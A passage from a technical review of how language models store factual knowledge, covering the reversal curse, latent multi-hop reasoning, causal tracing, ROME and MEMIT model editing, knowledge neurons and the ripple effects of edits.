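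Allen-Zhu and Li reached the same conclusion at about the same time by training models from scratch on their 100,000 invented biographies, each of which began with the person's name. They trained the models on reverse questions, which give details and ask for the name, about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero, even when a question listed all six details about a person and asked only for the first name. Rewording the biographies, shuffling their sentences and using larger models didn't help. The models succeeded only if some details came before the name in the training text. As an illustration, they also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the sentence after a given one 65.9% of the time, but the sentence before it only 0.8% of the time.

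Their models had trouble even recalling part of an object. A model that could give someone's full birth date might fail to give the year alone, because the month and day always came first in training. It had to write "October 2" before it could write "1996". We would expect this if the model had memorised the date as a sequence of words. A model that stored facts in a graph could store the year separately or extract it from the full date.

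Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 has no difficulty inferring "B is A" when the prompt states "A is B". The model can then attend to both names at once, whereas it has to retrieve a fact learned in training from its weights, starting from whichever name the question contains.

### Fixing the reversal curse

Newer models trained in the ordinary way still have this problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025, and it too scored near 0% on reversed facts. They also trained a small model from scratch on 1,000 entities, 20 relations and the inverses of those relations. Its training text contained 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sentences, leaving out only the reverses of 200 facts. The model still scored near zero on these, although a model that represented relations and their inverses should have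 been able to fill them in from so many examples of both directions.

They compared ordinary training with two methods that hide words. In masked language modelling, the model sees the text on both sides of a hidden word and has to fill it in. The other method keeps an ordinary left-to-right model but puts a copy of the sentence with hidden words before the full sentence. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the subject:

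| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked copy before the sentence | Subject never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities and relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words ("femp", "glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that a model learns to go from object to subject only if it is trained to produce the subject. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had done this more directly by training on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. They explain that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text aren't enough because a few facts are extremely common but most are rare, and many of the rare ones never appear in the other order.

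A successful fix could mean that the model stores each fact once and can retrieve it in either direction, or that it stores the fact twice, once for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activity inside the MLP layers when the models answered a forward question and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart. They then subtracted one pattern from the other and trained a probe to recognise such differences. With the masked copy, the probe couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it confused them with two facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

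This is good evidence against a single record that looks the same from both ends, but weaker evidence against a shared operator. A forward question goes from subject to object and its reverse goes from object to subject, so the activity would differ even if the model used one matrix for the relation and its transpose for the inverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe could detect only a linear pattern in the differences.

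Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, argue that the failure is not inherent in left-to-right models. By changing the training data, they raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. These 2026 studies all use fairly small models and artificial facts. They show that training a model on a fact in one direction still doesn't teach it the other direction. They don't measure how often the largest current models fail on real facts, many of which appear in both orders in the training text.

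### Families in which the inverse worked

Kim and colleagues, whose work appeared earlier as an example of RESCAL's form inside a transformer, found conditions under which ordinary next-token training was enough. They trained models with 206 million parameters and 12 layers on 1,000 invented families of ten people. A family has three couples, each with a son and a daughter, and eight relations connect its members: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. Each family therefore has 36 facts. The training text included all 36 for 500 of the families, but for the other 500 it left out the 12 facts that name someone's father or mother.

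In one of these incomplete families, the text includes the facts that Jacob's wife is Jamie and that Jamie's son is Dalton. The test question is who Dalton's mother is. A model can answer it if it has learned from the complete families how "son" relates to "mother".

All 27 models memorised the training text perfectly. Whether they could answer the test questions depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With weight decay below 1.0, every model failed. With higher values, some models answered nearly all the questions and others failed, depending on the random seed. Kim and colleagues compared models that scored under 40% with models that scored over 98%. A model that could identify only which people in the family were mothers would get a third of the questions right by guessing, so the models scoring under 40% had learned little about individual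 parents.

Kim and colleagues used a bilinear probe, which fits a RESCAL matrix for each relation, to see what the successful models had learned. The target scores were 1 for true subject-object pairs and 0 for all others. They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 different ones. Chance was again one third. In the successful models, the probe's accuracy exceeded 95% in layers 6 to 9. Linear operators and translations stayed near or below chance in these layers, except for a translation that worked for husband and wife. In the failing models, no form worked consistently, although a few models had a usable linear operator for a single relation.

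Both groups of families in this test came from the 500 with complete training text. So the failing models had learned these facts as well as the successful ones, but had stored them differently. This shows that correct answers to questions framed as triples don't reveal how a model represents relations.

The bilinear form would also explain how the successful models reverse a relation, because transposing a RESCAL matrix gives the inverse relation. Kim and colleagues tested whether the transpose of the matrix for "husband" picks out wives, and whether the transpose for "sister" picks out brothers. They also chained relations by multiplying matrices, so that the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" acted as a matrix for "father". Both tests worked in the same middle layers of the successful models and failed in the other models. However, the transpose tests covered only spouses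 and siblings, while the models were tested on reversing parent relations. The inverse of "son" can be either "mother" or "father", so a transpose alone wouldn't determine which is correct.

Finally, Kim and colleagues edited facts by retraining part of one MLP layer until the model named a different member of the same family as a person's husband. All the models learned the new answer. They then asked the models for the new husband's wife, the children's father and the new husband's children. The successful models usually changed these answers to match, but the failing models almost never did. Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over, though much of this correlation could reflect the gap between two very different groups of models. The edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear form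 is clearest.

The model learned these consequences from the data, in which a mother's husband is always her children's father, so the edit was right for this invented world. In real families, the husband isn't always the father, and replacing a husband in Wikidata wouldn't change anyone's father. A model that made the same inference about real families would make mistakes about people who remarry.

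Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain this structure, and they doubt that one form would cover all of those models' knowledge. Their training was unusual. The weight decay was at least ten times the 0.1 common for large language models. Each family's facts appeared in 1,000 different orders in each of the 20 passes through the data. The facts were complete and regular, with only eight relations.

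The layout of the text may also matter. In their experiments on invented entities, Coda-Forno and colleagues put each fact in its own document, and next-token training failed. Here, one document covered a whole family, so the model often had to produce Jamie's name a few sentences after one about Dalton. This gave it some practice in getting from a child to a mother. Ordinary web pages provide such practice for famous families but not for most people.

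### From Dallas to Austin

Chaining combines two facts through an entity they share. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, one can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, and the question doesn't mention it. If a model writes out its reasoning, "Texas" becomes part of the text, and the model then needs only the second fact. If it has to answer immediately, both steps must happen in one pass through its layers.

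A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts, so the model could have associated them directly, or it could have read the whole combined fact somewhere. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) try to remove such shortcuts by testing the model on questions with parts deleted. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they drop the question if the model already says "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

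The other approach is to look for the bridge entity inside the model. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, did this with 45,595 two-hop prompts and three sizes of Llama 2. For the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They replaced another song title with "Superstition" and used the logit lens to see whether the score for "Stevie" rose at the end of the description. It rose in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. When they artificially strengthened this signal, the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

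On average, that is only moderate evidence of chaining. But up to 23% of the question types showed both effects in more than 80% of cases, so the model seems to chain some pairs of relations but not others. Larger models were better at recalling the bridge but no better at using it.

### When each step happens

Biran and colleagues looked for the layers where six Llama and Pythia models carry out the two steps. They copied a hidden state into a different prompt that makes the model describe the entity represented by that state. This method, Patchscopes, can reveal names that the logit lens misses. When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer was readable at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86%. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity appeared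 at layer 8 on average and the final answer at layer 17.

This order creates a difficulty for a transformer but not for a graph, which stores Lennon's facts once and lets any query reach them. A transformer can't return to an earlier layer, so if the early layers hold the facts about Lennon and his name emerges only after them, the model can't use those facts unless later layers also contain them. In all six models, MLP layers promoted the answer at the last position more often than attention did, whereas attention had done this more often for single facts in GPT-2. Perhaps the second step relies on another lookup in the late MLP layers.

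To test whether models run out of suitable layers, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model failed even though it could answer each half separately. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, then let the model continue, so that its early layers could be used again. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This fits their explanation well, but luck probably accounts for some of the successes, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and a question counted as a success if any one pair worked.

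The steps don't always appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied Patchscopes to longer chains. In four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at the last position around layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate entity didn't appear there until layer 19. A model that completed the four steps in sequence at that position would show the opposite order. Some of the steps could have happened earlier, at the subject's name, or the model could have arrived at a likely answer without going through the chain.

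The clearest case of a model using the bridge is the Dallas question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which internal features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a step that represents Texas. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, when they replaced Texas with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The later layers applied "capital of" to whichever state they received, which is what following a second edge would look like. But this is one question in one model, and the result doesn't rule out an additional direct link from Dallas to Austin.

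### Two routes to the same answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that models solve some two-step tasks by working out the intermediate answer and others without doing so. They gave Llama 3 3B a variety of these tasks and used the logit lens on the examples it solved. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. The director's name never appeared when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. In 82% of examples, the signal for the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong. The signal was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks ($r^2$ = 0.22).

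They suggest that a model goes directly to the answer when a single translation leads from the question's input to its output. To test this, they fitted one translation vector per task, from the subjects' input vectors to the answers' unembedding rows. Tasks with a better fit showed less of the intermediate step ($r^2$ = 0.65). In graph terms, the model would have a separate edge from a film to its director's birth year and wouldn't need to identify the director first.

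The fit may overstate how much the model retrieves directly. It uses only the first token of each answer, and the birth years of film directors mostly begin with similar digits, so one fixed vector could be close to all of them without distinguishing one director from another. The logit lens can also miss a name that the model represents in another form, although Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with Patchscopes.

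### How often chaining succeeds

The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it can answer both halves. For a graph it would be zero. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it on four tasks:

| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing | 41% → 31% |
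| GPT-4o → o4-mini, which reasons in writing | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size helps less and less, and the gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. Written reasoning helps more in OpenAI's models than in DeepSeek's. The paired models also differ in other ways, so some of the improvement may not come from reasoning.

Allen-Zhu and Li had shown the value of written steps in a more controlled experiment. They gave each of 100 fields of study a "luckiness" number, then asked the model for the remainder when the number for a person's field is divided by five. The model could name people's fields with 98% accuracy. Yet after 50,000 training examples, it answered only 31.6% of questions about people outside those examples correctly, compared with 20% by chance. When it wrote down the field first, it reached 99.3%. Training with written steps hardly helped when the model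 later had to answer directly.

The strongest models have improved a good deal at answering without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that are hard to answer by association, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Two newer models did much better, especially when the prompt ended with irrelevant filler, the numbers from 1 to 300:

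| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. Gemini's scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but may have missed some hidden reasoning. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better still.

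The filler numbers only give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. They carry no information about the question, and they don't let the model feed a result back into its first layer, as writing "Texas" would. Since they still help, a shortage of layers can't be the whole reason the model fails without them.

Following a chain also seems harder than recalling the same number of separate facts. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right when it had to add the answers to two unrelated questions, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. The chained questions use different facts, but the comparison suggests that the main difficulty is using one answer as the subject of the next question.

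Whether a model can chain two facts also depends on how it learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts in one pass, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training. Biran and colleagues' account suggests that ordinary training may store a common fact at several depths, where either step can use it, while brief fine-tuning may store a new one at a single depth.

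A strong model easily chains facts given in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each step, repeated the tables and the question, and it answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly. That task only requires matching words, but smaller models fail even at a similar one. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu reported on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and their advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Models therefore learn to chain facts gradually, even facts they have just read.

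### Stored but out of reach

A defender of the graph hypothesis can reply that these failures concern retrieval, not storage. A phone book sorted by name contains the owner of every number, but finding the owner of a given number means searching entry by entry. A model might likewise store each triple and lack only a way to retrieve it starting from the object.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, it found that models that can't produce a name from its description can still choose the name in a multiple-choice question. But the choices put the name in the prompt, so the model needs only the forward direction. It can recall the description for each name and check which one matches. GPT-4 got around the problem in a similar way when Allen-Zhu and Li asked it for the Bible verse before a given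 one. It wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number.

The evidence on inversion shows that a fact is stored under its subject. If the object could also partly activate the fact, then given the object, the right name should be at least slightly more probable than a random one, but Berglund and colleagues found no difference. The fixes that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested also failed whenever the model had not been trained to predict the subject. The exception is the families that Kim and colleagues studied, where one structure served both directions.

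The reply is much stronger for chaining. Copying a hidden state back to an earlier layer adds no facts to the model, yet it let the model answer many questions it had previously failed. Written steps and filler don't change the weights either. In these cases the model must already have held the facts it needed, but it couldn't access the second fact at the point where the first answer became available. A graph database doesn't have this restriction, because a query can follow its edges in any order and as often as needed.

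## Changing one stored triple

An editor of a knowledge graph can correct a fact and its consequences by replacing one object. If language models stored facts as triples, a researcher should be able to do the same by changing a small part of a model's weights. Hernandez and colleagues used linear operators to compute edits to a subject's vector within a single prompt. Changing the weights is a harder test because it can affect everything the model writes afterwards, including answers about other subjects.

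Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2) and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards.

### Tracing the effect of the subject's name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the right place to make a change. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

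1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but put one of the saved hidden states back in its place.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the amount of probability it restores to the right answer $o$:

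$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Across 1,000 statements given to GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and add facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues later reached a similar account using other methods.

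The noise hides the subject but leaves the relation intact. Restoring a hidden state may therefore bring back everything the model associates with the Space Needle, so tracing can't show that the state holds one particular triple.

### Writing a new object into one matrix

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as an associative memory that maps a key $\mathbf{k}$, the activity of all the layer's neurons, to a value $W\mathbf{k}$. Changing Miles Davis's birthplace to Seattle would take three steps.

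The researcher first finds the key, $\mathbf{k}_*$, by running the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Miles Davis", and averaging the neurons' activity at "Davis".

Next comes the value. Gradient descent searches for a vector $\mathbf{z}$ that makes the model answer "Seattle" when it replaces the layer's output at "Davis":

$$\mathbf{v}_* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j -\log P_{\mathbf{z}}(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\mathbf{z}}(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

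Here $o^*$ is the new object, $x_j$ is a random opening, $p$ is the prompt "Miles Davis was born in" and $p'$ is the prompt "Miles Davis is a". The second term keeps the model's continuations of $p'$ close to what they were before the edit.

The last step changes the matrix so that the key leads to the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top\mathbf{k}_*}.$$

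$C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys commonly occur. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $\mathbf{k}_*$ gives exactly $\mathbf{v}_*$. The output for any other key $\mathbf{k}$ also changes, in proportion to $(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top\mathbf{k}$. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the output for a musician whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with Davis's changes a tenth as much as the output for Davis.

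The relation enters only through the prompt $p$ in the second step. The key is the same for Davis's birthplace, his instrument and every other fact about him, because the model processes "Davis" before it reaches "was born in". After the edit, the layer outputs $\mathbf{v}_*$ at his name whatever the question is, and later layers must extract the birthplace from it. Only the second term of the search protects his instrument, and it covers a single prompt. Still, the value seems to carry some trace of the relation, since *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to identify the edited relation from the changed matrix.

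The update also works on data other than facts. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a teaching summary, explains that researchers had already used the same mathematics on image-generating networks, for instance to put hats on horses.

### How well single edits work

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After each edit, they checked whether the false object had become more probable than the true one, both in the edited prompt and in rephrased versions. They also checked that the true object was still ahead for similar subjects. The table gives the share of successes in GPT-J:

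| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The result for rephrased prompts is good evidence against the sentence table described at the beginning, where correcting one row leaves the other phrasings wrong. However, the scores only compare the false object with the true one. The false object led by an average of 99.4 percentage points in the edited prompts and 74.1 in the rephrased ones, so the edit was weaker when the wording changed.

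Edits also affected what the model wrote when it wasn't asked for the edited fact. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, so the change hadn't spread to him. The model may have adjusted related facts about Curie to fit the new one, but a stronger association between Curie and medicine would be enough to produce the same kind of text.

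### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the desired values as the columns of $M_1$, the change to a layer's matrix is

$$\Delta = (M_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ determines how much weight the old associations get. ROME forces the new value to be exact, while MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new associations. It also spreads the change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

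After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits at once, GPT-J favoured the new object in 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the rephrased ones. The score for similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, which had to make the edits one at a time, started getting worse at 32 edits. By 10,000 edits, all three of its scores were around 50%, the same as guessing between the two objects. In a separate test on 10,000 true facts, MEMIT raised accuracy from 26.4% to 96.7% and hardly affected accuracy on unrelated facts.

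A deployed model would need corrections at different times, which is harder than making them all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time with ROME and MEMIT, making up to 2,000 edits with MEMIT. The scores for similar subjects declined steadily with both methods. The model also forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. New edits with ROME kept succeeding until the model suddenly broke down.

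A graph database can take any number of edits without this kind of damage, but the damage doesn't rule out that the model stores triples. The entries in Nichani and colleagues' associative memory also interfere with one another, so a model could store triples that way and still deteriorate as edits accumulate.

### A few neurons per fact

Before ROME, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had looked for a smaller unit of storage, a handful of neurons for each fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides. To score a neuron, they raised its activity from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

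$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha.$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" defines a fact's knowledge neurons as those that scored highly in many phrasings of the fact. On average, a fact had 4.1 of them. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.2, and two with different relations shared 0.1. Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%.

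Editing was less successful. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old object's word vector from these neurons' output weights and added the new object's. The new object became the top answer in 34.4% of cases. The same change to random neurons never worked.

They also tried to erase whole relations, which bears more directly on claim 3. For "place of birth", they zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. Perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the right answers lower probability, rose by 107% for birthplaces and by 1% for other relations. When they erased work locations, it rose by 141% for that relation and by 10% for others. Like the relation-specific neurons that Liu and colleagues found in Llama-2, these neurons affect one relation more than others.

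The small number of neurons per fact is partly a result of the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar and found equally small sets. One neuron in BERT responded to "this" and "that", and another to "these" and "those". Switching off the second made plural words less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't plural but tends to come before plural nouns. In tests of agreement between words like "this" or "these" and their nouns, changing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

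Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge. Their results show that finding a few influential neurons isn't enough to identify a stored triple, since the same method also finds such neurons for grammar, which involves no triple. But the same layers could store both facts and grammar, so the results don't show that facts are stored elsewhere.

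In their tests of ROME, an edited GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This is consistent with how ROME works, because it computes its key from the tokens of one name, and a synonym produces a different key. ROME seems to edit what the model associates with a name, whereas an edit in Wikidata applies to all of an entity's names because they lead to the same numbered item.

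Niu and colleagues also edited a model to say that the capital of Canada is Rome. When a sentence began with "Ottawa", the edited model still said that Ottawa was the capital of Canada. This adds little to the reversal curse, the finding that ordinary training also teaches a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each direction needs its own edit.

### Where a fact is and where it can be changed

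The success of ROME seemed to confirm causal tracing, since edits worked well in the layers that tracing had picked out. Hase and colleagues checked this for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each of them at several different layers. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability an edit achieves:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}.$$

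ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6, its usual layer in GPT-J, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods normally change, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

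Nearly all the edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other scores and editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since each layer adds to the hidden state, an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. The new fact might then override the original without removing it from the weights. A successful edit therefore shows that a researcher can insert a triple in that layer, but not that the model had stored the old one there.

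### Editing the relation instead of the object

If Lyon's twin city changes from Beirut to Manila, a graph can answer both "What is Lyon's twin city?" and "How are Lyon and Manila related?" from the new triple. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, tested whether an edit aimed at one question changes the answer to the other. These are the results for ROME in GPT-2 XL, with the average lead in probability of the new answer over the old one in brackets:

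| Edit aimed at | New object ahead | New relation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The object | 99.9% (97.9 points) | 96.1% (0.17 points) |
| The relation | 27.9% (−3.7 points) | 100.0% (86.7 points) |

Editing the relation hardly affected the object. The score was 27.9%, compared with the 22.2% that Meng and colleagues measured in the same model without editing.

The score in the other direction was much higher, at 96.1%, but the average lead was just 0.17 percentage points. Edits to knowledge neurons scored 83% on the relation question even though they mostly failed to change the object, which suggests that much of the 96.1% doesn't come from the edit either. In both directions, then, the edit mainly changed the answer it was aimed at, whereas editing a single record that served both questions would have changed both answers.

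In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the same group added noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's and traced the effect over 1,207 statements. With this noise, the important components were higher MLP layers and middle and upper attention layers. The group concludes that models store relations and entities separately, with relations partly in attention layers. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) instead chose the fifth MLP layer for editing relations.

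Tracing is weak evidence for either location. Attention has to carry the relation's words to the end of the prompt, so restoring attention would help even if it only moved the information and didn't store it. The results of Hase and colleagues also make it doubtful that tracing the relation would find the best place to edit it.

### Whether the consequences follow

If an edit changes Miles Davis's birthplace to Seattle, the model should also give Washington as the state he was born in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such further changes ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for them. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), the benchmark tests logical generalisation, two kinds of two-step question, other names for the subject, facts that should survive the edit, and the subject's other relations. In the Davis example, the model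 should also give Seattle when the question uses his full name, and still give the trumpet as his instrument.

Editing methods often failed these tests. The best results came from stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights. MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, uses chains of two, three and four steps, and *RIPPLECOT* reports that edited models generally do worse as the number of steps grows. Niu and colleagues cite figures from Yao and colleagues in which edits carried over to rephrased questions about 90% of the time but to consequences only about 50% of the time. In one example, an edit moves the engineer Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to Harvard, so the model should name Boston as the city where he studied.

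The difficulty of chaining facts in one pass could explain many of these failures. ROME adds the new object at the subject's name in a middle layer, which may be too late for the model to use what its earlier layers hold about Seattle. Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids this problem because the model can process the word "Seattle" from its first layer.

An edit can also fail because of ROME's key. A question about the birthplace of the bandleader on *Kind of Blue* doesn't mention Miles Davis by name. The model may represent him in a later layer without producing the neuron activity at the edited layer that leads to the new value. In a graph, every path to Davis ends at the same node, so a query would find the new value by any route.

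More recent work still treats the consequences of an edit as an open problem. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest kind of ripple effect, although *RIPPLECOT* had reported the worst results on two-step questions. *ChainEdit* uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. This may make the model more consistent, but if the editing method has to apply the rules, its success isn't evidence that the model connects the facts by itself. Edits can spread without such help in some small transformers, such as those with bilinear structure that Kim and colleagues trained.

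It isn't always clear which consequences should follow, either. If Davis had been born in Seattle, his parents might have lived there, or they might have been travelling. This question doesn't arise in a graph, where an edit changes only what the paths and rules determine. Kim and colleagues cite a later paper by Hase and others, *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024), which treats editing as belief revision and argues that this has no simple solution. Some failures on these benchmarks may therefore occur because the correct answer is unclear.

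Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal vectors. This fits ROME's formula, in which an edit has more effect on subjects whose keys are similar to the edited subject's key, even if no triple connects them.

According to Kim and colleagues, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that edits can do more serious damage by breaking the overall structure of the knowledge a model has learned, and that this damage occurs alongside failures in reasoning. If the positions of entity vectors encode many facts at once, as in the geometric memories described earlier, moving one vector to change one fact could disturb the others. This damage would be easier to avoid if each relation had its own part of the vector,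 as in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*.

### A record for the triple or for the subject

If the weights held one record per triple, two facts about Miles Davis would have different keys. In ROME and MEMIT they have the same key, which matters when someone wants to change both his birthplace and his instrument. Suppose the first edit needs the value $\mathbf{v}_1$ and the second needs $\mathbf{v}_2$. MEMIT minimises the squared error, and for these two requests alone the best result is

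$$\hat{W}\mathbf{k} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{v}_1 + \mathbf{v}_2).$$

Each fact then gets only half of the change computed for it. This may sometimes be enough, but the two edits interfere with each other even though their triples don't conflict. CounterFact rarely tests this case, because its 21,919 records have 20,391 different subjects. MEMIT handled batches of up to 700 edits that mixed two relations well, but those batches covered many subjects, so they don't show that it can change several facts about one subject.

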